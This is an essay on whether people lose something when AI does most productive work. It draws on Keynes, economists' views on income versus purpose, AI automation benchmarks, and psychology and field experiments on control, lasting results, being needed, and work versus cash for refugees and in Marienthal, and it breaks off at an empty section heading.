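# Human Agency and Meaningful Contribution in an Economy Run Largely by AI

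## What it means to contribute and not only consume

If AI systems come to do most productive work, people could have plenty without playing any part in producing it. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have each asked whether that would be a loss, and of what kind. Two retired neighbours, for example, might have the same pension, similar houses and equally good health. One drives people to hospital appointments three mornings a week, and somebody has to replace her when she catches flu. The other travels, watches films and eats well, and nobody outside his house has to change their plans if he is ill. Many people would say that she has something he lacks, even though their incomes are the same.

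*Agency* is the capacity to choose, act and bring about results that reflect one's own aims. A *contribution* is an action, paid or unpaid, that leaves something other people value in a better state than it would have been in without the person. A *consumer-only existence* is a life with ample goods and services but no part in producing anything others rely on. The neighbour with the films has agency, since he picks his trips and they go as he planned, but he makes no contribution. A warehouse packer who follows instructions from a headset all day does contribute, since the parcels arrive and people are glad of them, but has very little agency because so little of the day reflects the packer's own aims.

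The words "without the person" mean that a contribution is measured against what would have happened otherwise, so its size depends on who or what else was ready to do the job. Suppose a driverless taxi would have taken the same patients at the same hour. The useful output (the good a piece of work does, whoever or whatever performs it) is then much the same with or without the volunteer. Her attributable contribution, the part she believes would not exist without her, may be only the conversation on the way.

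The definition does not require a wage. A son who looks after his father contributes, as does a programmer who maintains open-source software in the evenings or a painter whose pictures other people like to look at. By the same definition, an employee who is paid to write a weekly report that nobody reads contributes nothing by writing it.

Employment figures are therefore a poor guide to how much people do for one another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, the economist Betsey Stevenson (2019) gives the example of American women in the 1970s, who took paid jobs and bought clothes and cake mixes instead of sewing and baking from scratch. Their work moved from the home, where statisticians usually don't count it, to paid jobs, where they do, and it is hard to say whether the total rose or fell. Men spend less time in paid jobs than they did in the 1960s, but more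 time working if childcare and housework are counted. So employment could fall while people contribute more. Stevenson hopes that higher incomes will let people spend less time working for pay and more time looking after friends and family.

### The income problem and the purpose problem

People who worry about AI and work often raise two problems together, the *income problem* of how people will live without wages and the *purpose problem* of what they will do that matters. Stevenson insists on treating them separately, and economists' answers to the two do look quite different.

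Economists are fairly confident that the income workers lose to AI could be replaced. In September 2017 the University of Chicago's business school asked 41 leading American economists whether robots and AI were likely to create benefits large enough to compensate the workers who lost wages. None disagreed, and 10 per cent were uncertain. Whether anyone would pay that compensation is less clear. Stevenson notes that the top 1 per cent of Americans took around 10 per cent of income in 1980 and nearly 20 per cent by the time she wrote, which gives little reason to expect that the gains would be shared. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030 by economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reaches a similar conclusion. In its fastest-growth scenarios, the wages and job prospects of knowledge workers suffer while society as a whole becomes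 far richer, and it describes the challenge as spreading the gains broadly.

Spreading the gains would not help the neighbour with the films, who already has his share. A basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, with no duty to work) is also aimed at the income problem, while a job guarantee (a public promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one) tries to address both lack of income and lack of purpose. Conversely, a woman who gives up her job to nurse a parent has plenty of purpose but may be unable to pay the rent.

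Stevenson reports that economists' concern about jobs rests on a belief that work matters apart from the income it provides. She also expects lost income to be easier to replace than lost status. People in mid-career resist starting again, she writes, and resent progress that leaves them diminished.

### Keynes's permanent problem

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, is the best-known early statement of the purpose problem. Keynes first gave the essay as a talk to small societies in 1928, including one at a school, and expanded his notes into a lecture in June 1930, during a worldwide depression.

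Keynes argued that if capital and technical skill kept accumulating as they had for two centuries, compound growth would make people in the advanced countries four to eight times as well off in a hundred years. He divided human needs into those people feel whatever their neighbours have and those they feel only because they want to be above their neighbours. He thought the second kind might have no limit, but that people would meet the first and then prefer to spend their energy on something other than getting richer. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, he expected the struggle for subsistence to be over or nearly so by about 2030. He also expected machines to put people out of work along the way, because ways of saving labour were appearing faster than new uses for it, but he thought this "technological unemployment" would be temporary.

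Keynes thought the lasting problem would be how to use freedom from economic need, how "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He looked forward to this with some dread. He believed evolution had fitted human beings for the economic struggle, and he doubted that ordinary people could drop the habits of countless generations in a few decades. The rich already had this freedom, and he thought most of those with "an independent income but no associations or duties or ties" had failed disastrously to use it well. He also quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing nothing forever, listening to heavenly singing but taking no part in it. Keynes replied that life would be tolerable only for those who did take part in the singing. Meanwhile, he proposed sharing out the remaining work as widely as possible, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week.

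This is thin evidence. Keynes was giving his impression of a class he knew, and the idle rich of the 1920s differed from everyone else in more than their idleness. No country has yet tested how ordinary people would live with that much leisure. Annual working hours have fallen since 1970 in the rich countries that Stevenson compares, steadily in France, Germany and Japan and less in Britain and the United States. But they have fallen less than might have been expected from rising incomes, and many economists find it puzzling that people still do so much paid work.

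It is also unclear which problem Keynes had in mind. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine calls it the problem of "leisure occupation", and much of Keynes's essay fits that reading, since it is about how people will learn to fill empty time. Someone could fill that time well, with music and gardens, and still do nothing that anyone else relied on. Keynes might not have minded. He distrusted people who care more about the remote results of their actions than about the actions themselves, and compared them to a man who loves only his cat's kittens' kittens. But he also wrote that working for other people's prosperity would remain reasonable after working for one's own had ceased to be. That leaves people a way to contribute as long as somebody is still poor, but it hardly addresses what happens afterwards.

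### Three reasons for preserving contribution

People who want to protect contribution have different reasons. Some say that people want to contribute, much as they want decent housing, and that a rich society ought to let them. Others say that contributing is good for people because having a role makes them healthier or less lonely, whatever they say they prefer. Still others say that being useful to others is valuable in itself, whether or not the person wants it or feels better for it.

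The case of the charwoman shows how these views differ. She wanted never to do anything again, and Keynes thought she would have been wretched if she had got her wish. If she had been perfectly content instead, only someone who holds the last view could say she was missing anything.

Whether people want to contribute, whether contributing is good for them, and whether it has value of its own are questions that need different evidence. We can learn what people want from what they choose and how much pay they will give up to get it. Their choices are weaker evidence of what is good for them, since people can be wrong about that, so it is more useful to study people who keep an income but lose a role. We may find that most of the benefit came from company or a daily routine, in which case a club might serve as well as a job. No survey or experiment can settle whether contribution has value of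 its own, so philosophers have to argue from cases and principles. The remedies also differ. If wanting is all that counts, the problem would disappear once people stopped wanting to be useful, and Keynes did expect tastes and morals to change once wealth mattered less. Anyone who thinks contribution is valuable in itself would see the loss of that desire as part of the problem.

### Why the question is live in December 2026

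For most of the time since Keynes's lecture, the purpose problem was not urgent, because machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to others. AI has made it harder to assume that this will continue. On the Remote Labor Index, a test using real freelance projects, the best AI agent (a system that carries out many steps of work by itself) matched the human professional on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025 and 41.3 per cent in November 2026. These figures measure projects done to a professional standard, not jobs lost. But they show machines becoming able, within about a year, to do a good deal of the work through which people have made themselves useful.

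*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. An agent gets the client's brief and input files, and three human evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which a majority of the evaluators find the AI's work at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job.

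Part of the early rise came from better equipment. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best rate at 15.8 per cent, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The Center also found that projects which had taken people longer were no harder for the models, so the long hours a skilled job requires offer little protection from automation. The largest jump came with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The results table on the page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model at 41.3 per cent and the previous version at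 17.9.

A job involves more than completing such projects. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, and every project came with a complete brief. Brand and Burnham argued in February that even a perfect score would not mean the end of whole professions, and that workers would do less of the execution and more planning, delegating and checking. So far, companies report something closer to that than to mass dismissals. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Reduced hiring still matters for contribution, because people who are never hired miss out on a role, and layoff figures don't count them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting, with larger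 budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI.

How reassuring history is depends largely on whether AI resembles earlier machines. Stevenson shares economists' usual view that in the long run new jobs appear and people find new uses for human skills. Mazeika and colleagues reply that the electronic calculator replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs they moved to next. A system with general cognitive skills might learn the new jobs as they appear.

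It also matters how people use AI. In *automation*, AI performs a task with little human involvement, while in *augmentation* it helps a person who remains responsible for the task. Many tasks fall somewhere in between, so *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the choice as one between full and partial automation. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) uses a five-step Human Agency Scale. At the lowest step the AI needs no human involvement, at the middle step the human and the AI are equal partners, and at the highest step the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. The lowest two steps count as automation and the other three as augmentation.

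Whether AI use is mostly automation or augmentation depends heavily on the setting. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 77 per cent of use through Anthropic's programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, was automation and 12 per cent was augmentation. Among people chatting with Claude directly, the split was nearly even. It had changed little by February 2026, when augmentation made up 53 per cent of those conversations, according to the trade site PPC Land's count from later Anthropic data. These shares describe how an exchange went, which is not quite the same as who is responsible for the result. If a lawyer has Claude draft a whole contract, then checks and signs it, the data may count this as automation, though she is still responsible for the contract.

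People can be responsible for far more work than they do themselves, as is happening at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

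## Why people want to see their actions have effects

A man who bakes bread for a street party may enjoy several things. He decided what to bake and how, so he had *control over what happened*. The loaves on the table are a *visible result*, and he knows that he made them, which is *authorship*. Nobody else was bringing bread, so he also had the pleasure of *being needed*. If the neighbours praise the bread, he gets *recognition* too. In ordinary life these tend to come together, so it is hard to know which he would miss most. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out by designing tasks that give people only some of them.

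If machines did most of the work, a baker could still bake for himself. He would control how he worked, have the loaves and know that he made them. But machines could easily make his bread unnecessary to other people. So it matters a good deal whether people mainly want to affect the world or want others to need what they do.

### Competence and the three needs

In the 1930s and 1940s, most American research on motivation followed Clark Hull, who treated all behaviour as an attempt to reduce an uncomfortable tension such as hunger. According to the textbook page *competence motivation*, psychologists were looking for other motives by the time Hull died in 1952. The Harvard psychologist Robert White proposed one in *Motivation reconsidered* (1959). He pointed out that animals and children spend much of their time exploring and handling things when they are neither hungry nor afraid. Monkeys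 will work at a mechanical puzzle with no food in it, and a baby who discovers that kicking shakes a rattle will kick again.

White used the word *competence* for the capacity to deal effectively with one's surroundings. He called the urge to exercise it *effectance motivation*, and he thought that acting effectively was rewarding in itself. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace this idea back to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the "pleasure of being a cause".

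White's paper makes an argument from other people's studies and contains no new test. The argument is also more about agency than contribution, because a baby shaking a rattle has an effect but helps no one, and a video game might satisfy the same urge in an adult.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan later made competence one of three needs in their *self-determination theory*, along with autonomy and relatedness. People have *competence* when they can do things well, and *autonomy* when they act from choice rather than under pressure. *Relatedness* means caring about other people and feeling that they care in return. Deci and Ryan (2000) argue that nobody can fully explain what goals people pursue, or how well they do in life, without considering these needs. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) describes the needs as universal and compares them to food and water.

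Researchers usually measure these needs with questionnaires. One that Beiwen Chen and colleagues published in 2015 has 24 statements, about things like feeling free in what one takes on or confident of doing it well. Some statements describe having a need met and others describe having it thwarted, and people rate how true each one is on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues gave the questionnaire to about a thousand young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, those whose needs were better met reported higher well-being, whether or not they said they cared about having those needs met. That fits the view that meeting these needs is good for people regardless of what they say they want. But the finding is a correlation between answers on the same form, and cheerful people may simply rate everything more positively.

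In 1971, Deci measured students' motivation by leaving them alone for a few minutes with a puzzle and some magazines and timing how long they kept working on the puzzle. Students he had paid for each solution tended to lose interest once the payments stopped.

None of Deci and Ryan's three needs requires a person to be useful. A retired man who climbs mountains with good friends chooses his routes, climbs them well and has people who care about him, so he may meet all three needs without producing anything that others rely on. Relatedness comes closest to contribution because it includes caring for others, but he can care about his friends without doing any work for them. The theory therefore gives good reason to worry about a life of passive entertainment, but much less reason to worry about a life of absorbing hobbies.

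### Control over what happens

People may want to make decisions because they expect to decide better than someone else would. In an experiment in Switzerland, published in 2014 as *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tested whether people also value deciding for its own sake.

Two strangers play a game about a project that can succeed or fail. One of them, the *principal*, starts with the right to decide and can keep it or hand it to the other, the *agent*. Whoever decides chooses between two versions of the project, one slightly better for the principal and the other slightly better for the agent. The decider then sets an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success. Higher effort costs the decider more. The principal also states the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the decision. At exactly that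 level, she should find keeping control and giving it up equally attractive.

Later the experimenters turn her own choices into two lotteries, without telling her where the numbers came from. One has the odds and payments she would have faced if she had kept control, and the other has those she would have faced if the agent had made the minimum effort. For each lottery she names the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. If control had no value of its own, the two amounts should be the same. The value of control is therefore

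value of control = certain payment for the delegation lottery − certain payment for the control lottery.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, give an example of how much a person might value making a decision herself. A principal would make an effort of 50 if she kept control, and requires at least 40 from the agent if she delegates. Keeping control gives her a 50 per cent chance of 195 points and otherwise 75. Delegating gives her a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and otherwise 100. Suppose she says the first lottery is worth 140 points to her and the second 160. In the game she treated keeping control and delegating as equally good, so having the decision must have been worth the 20-point difference to her.

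Swiss principals valued control at an average of 27 points. Ferreira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 274 principals in France and Japan and found average values of 19 to 42 points, depending on the country and the version of the game. The principals valued the delegation lotteries 13 to 25 per cent more than the control lotteries, and about nine in ten valued control to some degree.

Ferreira and colleagues also tested why people value control. Some principals might dislike being subject to another person's decision, and others might enjoy power over somebody else's earnings. So in one version a computer program replaced the agent, leaving no other player. The principals still valued control at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. In another version the program decided on behalf of a person who could only wait for the outcome. By comparing the versions, the researchers concluded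 that people mainly wanted to carry out their own decisions. They found no clear sign that power over other people or independence from them added to the value of control.

This does not settle the motive, since a differently designed experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel found that independence mattered and power did not. The program also had little in common with modern AI, because it chose its effort at random and always picked the version of the project that was better for its own side. People who refuse to delegate a decision to such a program might willingly delegate it to an expert system.

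People also value other people's freedom to choose. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as bystanders. An overwhelming majority gave freedom some value of its own, and the results were similar in every country.

### A result that stays

People have limited interest in controlling a decision if nothing comes of it. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, studied what happens when people see their finished work undone. They paid 40 male Harvard students to build Bionicles, Lego figures with 40 pieces each. The first figure paid $2.00, the next $1.89, and the pay kept falling by 11 cents until it was two cents for the twentieth and any after that. Before each figure, the student heard how much he had earned and what the next one would pay, then decided whether to build it or stop.

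Half the students placed each finished figure on the desk and got a new box of pieces, so the figures accumulated in front of them. The other half had only two boxes. While a student built one figure, the experimenter took apart the previous one in front of him and put the pieces back in the box for him to reuse. The researchers named this the Sisyphus condition, after the king in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder up a hill forever.

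Students whose finished figures stayed on the desk built an average of 10.6 and earned $14.40. Those in the Sisyphus condition, whose figures didn't stay there, built 7.2 and earned $11.52. The median student in the first group stopped when the pay fell to $1.01 a figure, while the median student in the Sisyphus condition stopped at $1.40, about 40 per cent more. In a separate experiment, most people correctly guessed which group would build more, but on average they expected only about half the actual difference.

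The two groups had the same pay, instructions and figures. Every figure was identical, so keeping them added no variety, and the experimenter showed both groups a running count so that nobody in the Sisyphus condition would lose track. All the students knew they were helping with research, and nobody had any use for the figures in either condition. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of whether the work stays done and provides little evidence about usefulness.

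Even that evidence is ambiguous, because some of the students may have stopped early because they felt insulted by watching someone dismantle their work. Ariely and colleagues themselves remark that making people work for no reason is a way of asserting power over them.

Another result suggests that students in the Sisyphus condition lost interest in the job as a whole. Fast builders can earn more in an hour, so they have more reason to continue. Among students who kept their figures, fast builders did build many more, and the correlation between speed and output was 0.84. In the Sisyphus condition it was 0.25, which could easily be chance. Because practice makes people faster, the researchers repeated the comparison using only the time each student took to build their first figure, and the difference between the groups remained.

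The experiment had 20 students in each group, so it needs repeating, but nobody seems to have published an exact repeat on a larger scale. In the closest large follow-up, *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for short paid tasks. The workers clicked on the centre of each cell in medical images, for pay that fell from ten cents for the first image to two cents. A third of them learned beforehand that the researchers would throw their work away, and another third heard nothing about its purpose.

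The effects were smaller than in the Lego experiment. Of the workers who expected their labels to be discarded, 72.3 per cent completed at least one image, against 76.2 per cent of those who knew nothing about the purpose, a gap that may be due to chance. The two groups labelled about as many images as each other. The clearest difference was in accuracy, as the share of cells marked precisely was about seven percentage points lower among workers who expected their labels to be discarded. That is weak evidence of discouragement, though, because people have little reason to click carefully if nobody will look. When Chandler and Kapelner asked afterwards, these workers did not rate the task as noticeably less meaningful than the uninformed group did. Reading that their work will be discarded may affect people much less than watching it happen.

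### Having made it oneself

The students who kept their Lego figures had built them as well as seen them, and people seem to value things more because they made them. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named this the *IKEA effect* in a 2012 paper, after the company that sells unassembled furniture. They had some people assemble a plain IKEA storage box and let others inspect one already assembled. The builders offered an average of 78 cents to take the box home, and the others offered 48 cents.

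In another experiment, people folded paper cranes and frogs, mostly rather badly. They offered 23 cents for their own origami, while people who had not made it offered five cents for it and 27 cents for origami by experts. So the makers valued their amateur work nearly as much as other people valued skilled work, and they expected others to value it as highly as they did.

The extra value disappeared when people built something and then took it apart, or had to stop before finishing, so effort alone did not produce it. This also counts against the idea that builders simply grew fond of an object they had held for longer. They seem to have wanted a finished thing they could call their own, even though they were following instructions and had nothing to design.

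People may therefore still feel that they made something even when they had a lot of help. Someone who assembles a cabinet from factory-made parts can feel that she built it, and perhaps someone who puts together a report from AI-written parts can feel the same. Experiments in which people lose motivation after working with AI suggest that there is a limit. The origami results are also a reason to doubt people's own estimates of their attributable contribution. Someone who values their own poorly folded frog almost as highly as an expert's may also overestimate how much depended on them.

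### Being needed

The organisational psychologist Adam Grant studied what happens when workers learn how their jobs affect other people. He calls this effect on others *task significance*. His best-known experiments took place in a university call centre, where staff rang former students to ask for donations for scholarships. The callers seldom saw what happened to the money.

In a study that Grant and colleagues published in 2007, some fundraising callers spent a few minutes talking to a scholarship student. A month later they were spending 142 per cent more time on the phone than before and raising 171 per cent more money. Callers who only read a letter from the student showed no such improvement. In a further experiment in 2008, however, callers who read accounts by scholarship students did far better afterwards, by more than 100 per cent according to an article on the economics site VoxEU.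 Callers who read about how the job had helped former callers' careers did not improve.

Grant repeated the comparison with lifeguards at a swimming pool. Those who read about rescues by other lifeguards went on to work over 40 per cent more hours, while those who read about how lifeguards benefited from the job did not work more. Since both groups read encouraging stories about their occupation, the difference probably came from thinking about the swimmers they could help.

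These effects are much larger than those in the laboratory, and they were measured in people doing their actual jobs. However, the groups were small, and talking with a grateful student gives callers company and thanks as well as information. Learning that your work helps somebody is also different from learning that you in particular are needed. A caller might be delighted to hear about the scholarships but still know that a colleague could make the same calls.

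Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2014), in *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!*, came closer to testing whether people mind being unnecessary. They hired 413 students in Hangzhou, China, to type survey answers into a database for two hours. They told some students that the data was for an important project and that the researchers could not start until it was entered. They told the rest that someone had already entered the data and the analysis was under way, but one researcher thought it should be entered again. The students on the basic terms received a fixed wage, had no supervisor in the room and could use the internet whenever they liked, so they could slack off without losing anything.

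Students who believed the project needed their work did about 14 per cent more of it. A payment of one yuan for each completed survey, on top of the fixed wage, raised output by about 8 per cent. The job was equally dull whether or not students thought it was needed, and the completed database would have looked the same. But the assistant who introduced the unnecessary version also made it clear that she thought it was silly, which may itself have discouraged them.

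Chandler and Kapelner showed their remaining workers a similar appeal, a video that thanked them and explained that cancer researchers had more images than they could handle and needed help from ordinary people. In this group, 80.6 per cent completed at least one image. 45.6 per cent went on to do five or more, compared with 37.1 per cent of those who knew nothing about the purpose, but they were no more accurate. The ten images were doctored lookalikes, so it was enough for people to believe they were needed, and an employer or a government could take advantage of that.

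### Recognition, status and company

Recognition is the hardest component to separate from the others, because being thanked for something is also evidence that it mattered. Ariely and colleagues tried to reduce it to a minimum. Before the Lego experiment, they paid 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to search sheets of random letters for two s's in a row. They paid 55 cents for the first sheet and five cents less for each sheet after that.

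Some students wrote their names on each sheet, and the experimenter looked it over and filed it. They completed an average of 9.03 sheets, and almost half continued until the pay had dropped to nothing. A second group left their sheets anonymous, and the experimenter put each one on a pile without looking at it. These students averaged 6.77 sheets. For the third group, the experimenter shredded each sheet immediately, and the average was 6.34. Cheating was easy when the sheets were shredded, so students who cared only about money should have handed in more sheets in that group.

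The difference between the pile and shredder conditions was small enough to be chance, so in this experiment having nobody look at the work was about as discouraging as having it destroyed. This makes the Lego result harder to interpret, because students who saw their figures taken apart may have minded the experimenter's indifference more than the loss of the figures.

Kosfeld and colleagues go further and suggest that people respond to meaningful work mainly because of how it makes them look. In some of their Hangzhou sessions, the student who entered the most data received a smiley-face button in front of the others. This prospect raised output by 19 per cent when the students thought the work was unnecessary, but made no difference when they thought it was important. Students who thought the work was important could still have worked faster, because paying them for each survey increased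 their output. Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that the button and the sense of importance both appealed to a desire for a good image, so either one added little when the other was already present.

If so, people who seem to want to be useful may want status instead, which a rich society could provide by awarding medals. But the results have another possible explanation. A prize for typing in data suggests that someone at the research centre cares about the data, so the button may have persuaded students that a pointless job had a point. Students who already believed in the project didn't need persuading. The researchers observe that recognition seemed to give meaning to a meaningless task. The published version, *The effects of financial and recognition incentives across work contexts* (2017), says only that meaning and recognition "may operate via the same motivational channel".

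The students who worked hard without any prize did so in private, and nobody announced how much they had done, so if they were protecting an image, it was their image of themselves. Wanting to think of yourself as someone who does useful things is fairly close to wanting to do them. A medal would be a poor substitute for doing something useful if you knew you hadn't earned it.

Companionship explains less. The Harvard students all worked alone with an experimenter, whether or not they kept their figures, and the Mechanical Turk workers never met anyone. French and Japanese principals would pay to keep a decision even when the alternative was to leave it to a computer program. These people were responding to something other than companionship, though it may still be a large part of what people get from a real job.

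### Busyness, small stakes and differences between people

Perhaps people just dislike having nothing to do. Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang tested this in 2010 with students who had 15 minutes to fill between two questionnaires. The students could hand in the first one nearby and wait, or spend the time walking to a more distant place to hand it in. They got a sweet at either place. When the sweets were the same, 32 per cent chose to walk, compared with 59 per cent when the sweets were different but about equally popular. The walkers were happier afterwards, and in further tests busy people were happier even when the researchers gave them no choice.

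A dislike of idleness may get people to start working, but once they start, they still seem to care what becomes of the work. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people like to be busy but want a reason for it, and that a very poor reason will do. If that were all people wanted, invented errands would be enough to fill a life without work. But it can't explain the Lego result, because both groups were equally busy and the students whose figures were taken apart chose to stop sooner. It can't explain the Hangzhou result either, since everyone there had two hours of typing.

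It is hard to judge from such small sums how much people care about seeing their actions have effects. In France, 37 points were worth about 90 euro cents, in a session that paid around €35. The IKEA builders were bidding cents for a storage box. Ferreira and colleagues doubled the points at stake and found that participants still valued control, but even those stakes were far smaller than a salary. Chandler and Kapelner expect their results to apply to other short-term work, but not to long-term decisions such as choosing an occupation. The effect of having a purpose might fade after a month in the same job, or a pointless job might become harder to bear every year.

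The evidence suggests that culture matters less than one might expect. Chandler and Kapelner found no detectable difference between Indian and American workers in how much they cared about meaning, though they had predicted that the Indian workers, who more often relied on the site for their main income, would care less. Participants in Switzerland, France and Japan valued control, and students in China worked harder when they thought they were needed. But most of these people were students, and the online workers were about 30 on average, so they had little in common with a 58-year-old factory worker who has lost a job and doesn't expect another.

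Individuals differ more clearly than countries do. About one in ten of Ferreira and colleagues' principals put no positive value on control. Grant found that stories about the scholarships had more effect on newly hired callers who already cared a lot about helping others, and less on the most conscientious, who presumably worked hard anyway. Keynes's charwoman, who wanted to do nothing forever, may not have been so unusual. We can't learn from a single afternoon's Lego experiment how she would have felt after a year of doing nothing. For that we need evidence from people who gain or lose a role for much longer, such as the refugees in a camp to whom researchers offered either work or money.

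## What happens to people who have an income but no role

People who lose a job usually lose a wage too, so either loss could explain why they are unhappy afterwards. Unhappy people may also be more likely to lose their jobs. A fair test would assign people at random to either paid work or the same amount of money without work. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran this test with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh.

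### Work or money in a refugee camp

About 780,000 Rohingya fled an ethnic cleansing campaign in Myanmar in late 2017 and settled in camps in southern Bangladesh. They cannot legally take formal jobs there, and military checkpoints make informal work outside the camps risky. Aid agencies give them rice, lentils and oil. In one study of the camps, a typical man spent two and a half hours a day completely idle, and 78 per cent of participants showed at least mild depression on a standard questionnaire. Refugees often asked the researchers for *haather kaaj*, something to keep their hands busy.

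The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups. For eight weeks, a member of the team visited everyone weekly with a short survey. The control group received 50 taka a week, about 60 US cents, for answering it. The cash group received 450 taka a week for answering the same survey. The third group worked three days a week and earned an average of 450 taka. That was a lot of money in the camp, where average savings were 195 taka.

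The workers walked round their part of the camp four times a day and marked on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing, such as napping or sitting at a tea stall. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers explained that aid organisations wanted to understand how refugees lived in order to provide better services.

Hussam and colleagues measured wellbeing with an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, stability and a sense of control over one's life. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21 and cash raised it by 0.06, though the effect of cash could be chance. Among the workers, the severity of depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations. For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative to the violence in Myanmar had scored 0.26 standard deviations worse than the others when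 the study began. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Life satisfaction was the only part of the index that clearly improved with both cash and work.

When the eight weeks were over, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week of work. Each worker named the lowest wage he or she would accept, and the researchers then drew a wage at random, so nobody could gain by overstating it. Sixty-nine per cent were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people up to 200 taka to answer a brief survey instead, and 77 per cent still preferred the unpaid work. The paper's percentages vary slightly from place to place, but by any of them more than half of the workers turned down the money.

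Hope of future work probably does not explain how the workers felt. The researchers had told them that the organisation would not hire them again. To test whether job prospects mattered, the researchers gave half the participants a certificate to show other employers, and workers with a certificate felt no better than workers without one. Six weeks after the study ended, former workers were no more likely than the cash group to have a job or to expect one.

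### Why the job helped

Because the workers' shifts changed from week to week, the researchers could compare how they felt at different numbers of days since they last worked. Wellbeing was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each extra day, so being employed in name was not enough to maintain it.

Social contact and routine explained little of the difference between the workers and the cash group. The workers had about half a conversation more per day, and the extra conversations were on their days off. Some workers got a calendar of all their shifts and others learned their shifts week by week, but the two groups felt much the same. The workers and the cash group also spent their money in similar ways.

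Feeling valuable to the family seemed to matter more. The researchers asked people to rate their own value to their family on a scale where the person who brought the most value scored ten. Workers rated themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than the cash group did. Men accounted for nearly all this difference. Their rating rose if they had a job and fell if they received only cash, while women's rose in both cases. Hussam and colleagues suggest that men who expect to be breadwinners find a handout demeaning.

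Workers' sense of their value to the community rose less, and most of that rise disappeared once the researchers accounted for how people ranked themselves in their families. The researchers found little evidence that the job's community purpose made workers feel better, but this is a weak test of whether people care about being useful to strangers. All the workers heard the same explanation of why the data mattered, so nobody did the job believing it was pointless, as some of the students typing data in Hangzhou did. A woman could also be pleased to help her neighbours without thinking that this raised her rank among them.

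The family result suggests that people care about more than what they provide. Men in both groups brought home the same money, so their families could buy the same food, but those who had worked for it apparently felt more valuable.

Hussam and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn against applying the numbers elsewhere. The job, counting neighbours, was part-time and clerical, with a kind employer. The refugees were socially conservative, had lost their homes and had few other ways to spend their time. Women could take part only if their husbands allowed it. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether people would tire of the work.

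### Marienthal

The first detailed study of the effects of losing work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people that depended on one textile factory. The factory closed in 1929. A team from Vienna arrived about two years later, when only some 80 villagers had work, and kept records on 478 families, according to the history blog Migrant Knowledge (2020). Three of the team, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, published the results in 1933 as *Marienthal*.

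The villagers had much more free time but did less with it. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, reported that borrowing from the free library had fallen by half. People left free newspapers unread and resigned from political organisations that no longer charged them a subscription. In a record of his day, one man wrote "in the meantime midday comes around" for the hour between ten and eleven. Jahoda and colleagues called this leisure a "tragic gift".

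They also watched the main street from a hidden window and counted how often each passerby stopped. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, but only three of 32 women did. The women had lost their wages too, but they still had a household to run, which filled the day.

That comparison is useful because husbands and wives shared the same poverty. If poverty alone had slowed the men, it should have slowed their wives too. But the wives' brisk walking doesn't show that they were content, since a woman with no money and a family to feed may have hurried because she had to.

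Poverty certainly did a lot of harm. The villagers lived on about one schilling a day each, and half of them had only coffee and a little bread for supper. Lazarsfeld sorted them into the *unbroken*, who still made plans; the *resigned*, who had cut their wants to what they could get; and the *broken*, who had given up. The unbroken averaged 34 schillings a month, the resigned 30 and the broken 23. About sixty villagers had already emigrated, and they were probably among the more energetic. We therefore can't tell from Marienthal how the same people would have lived on a comfortable pension.

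### What jobs supply besides pay

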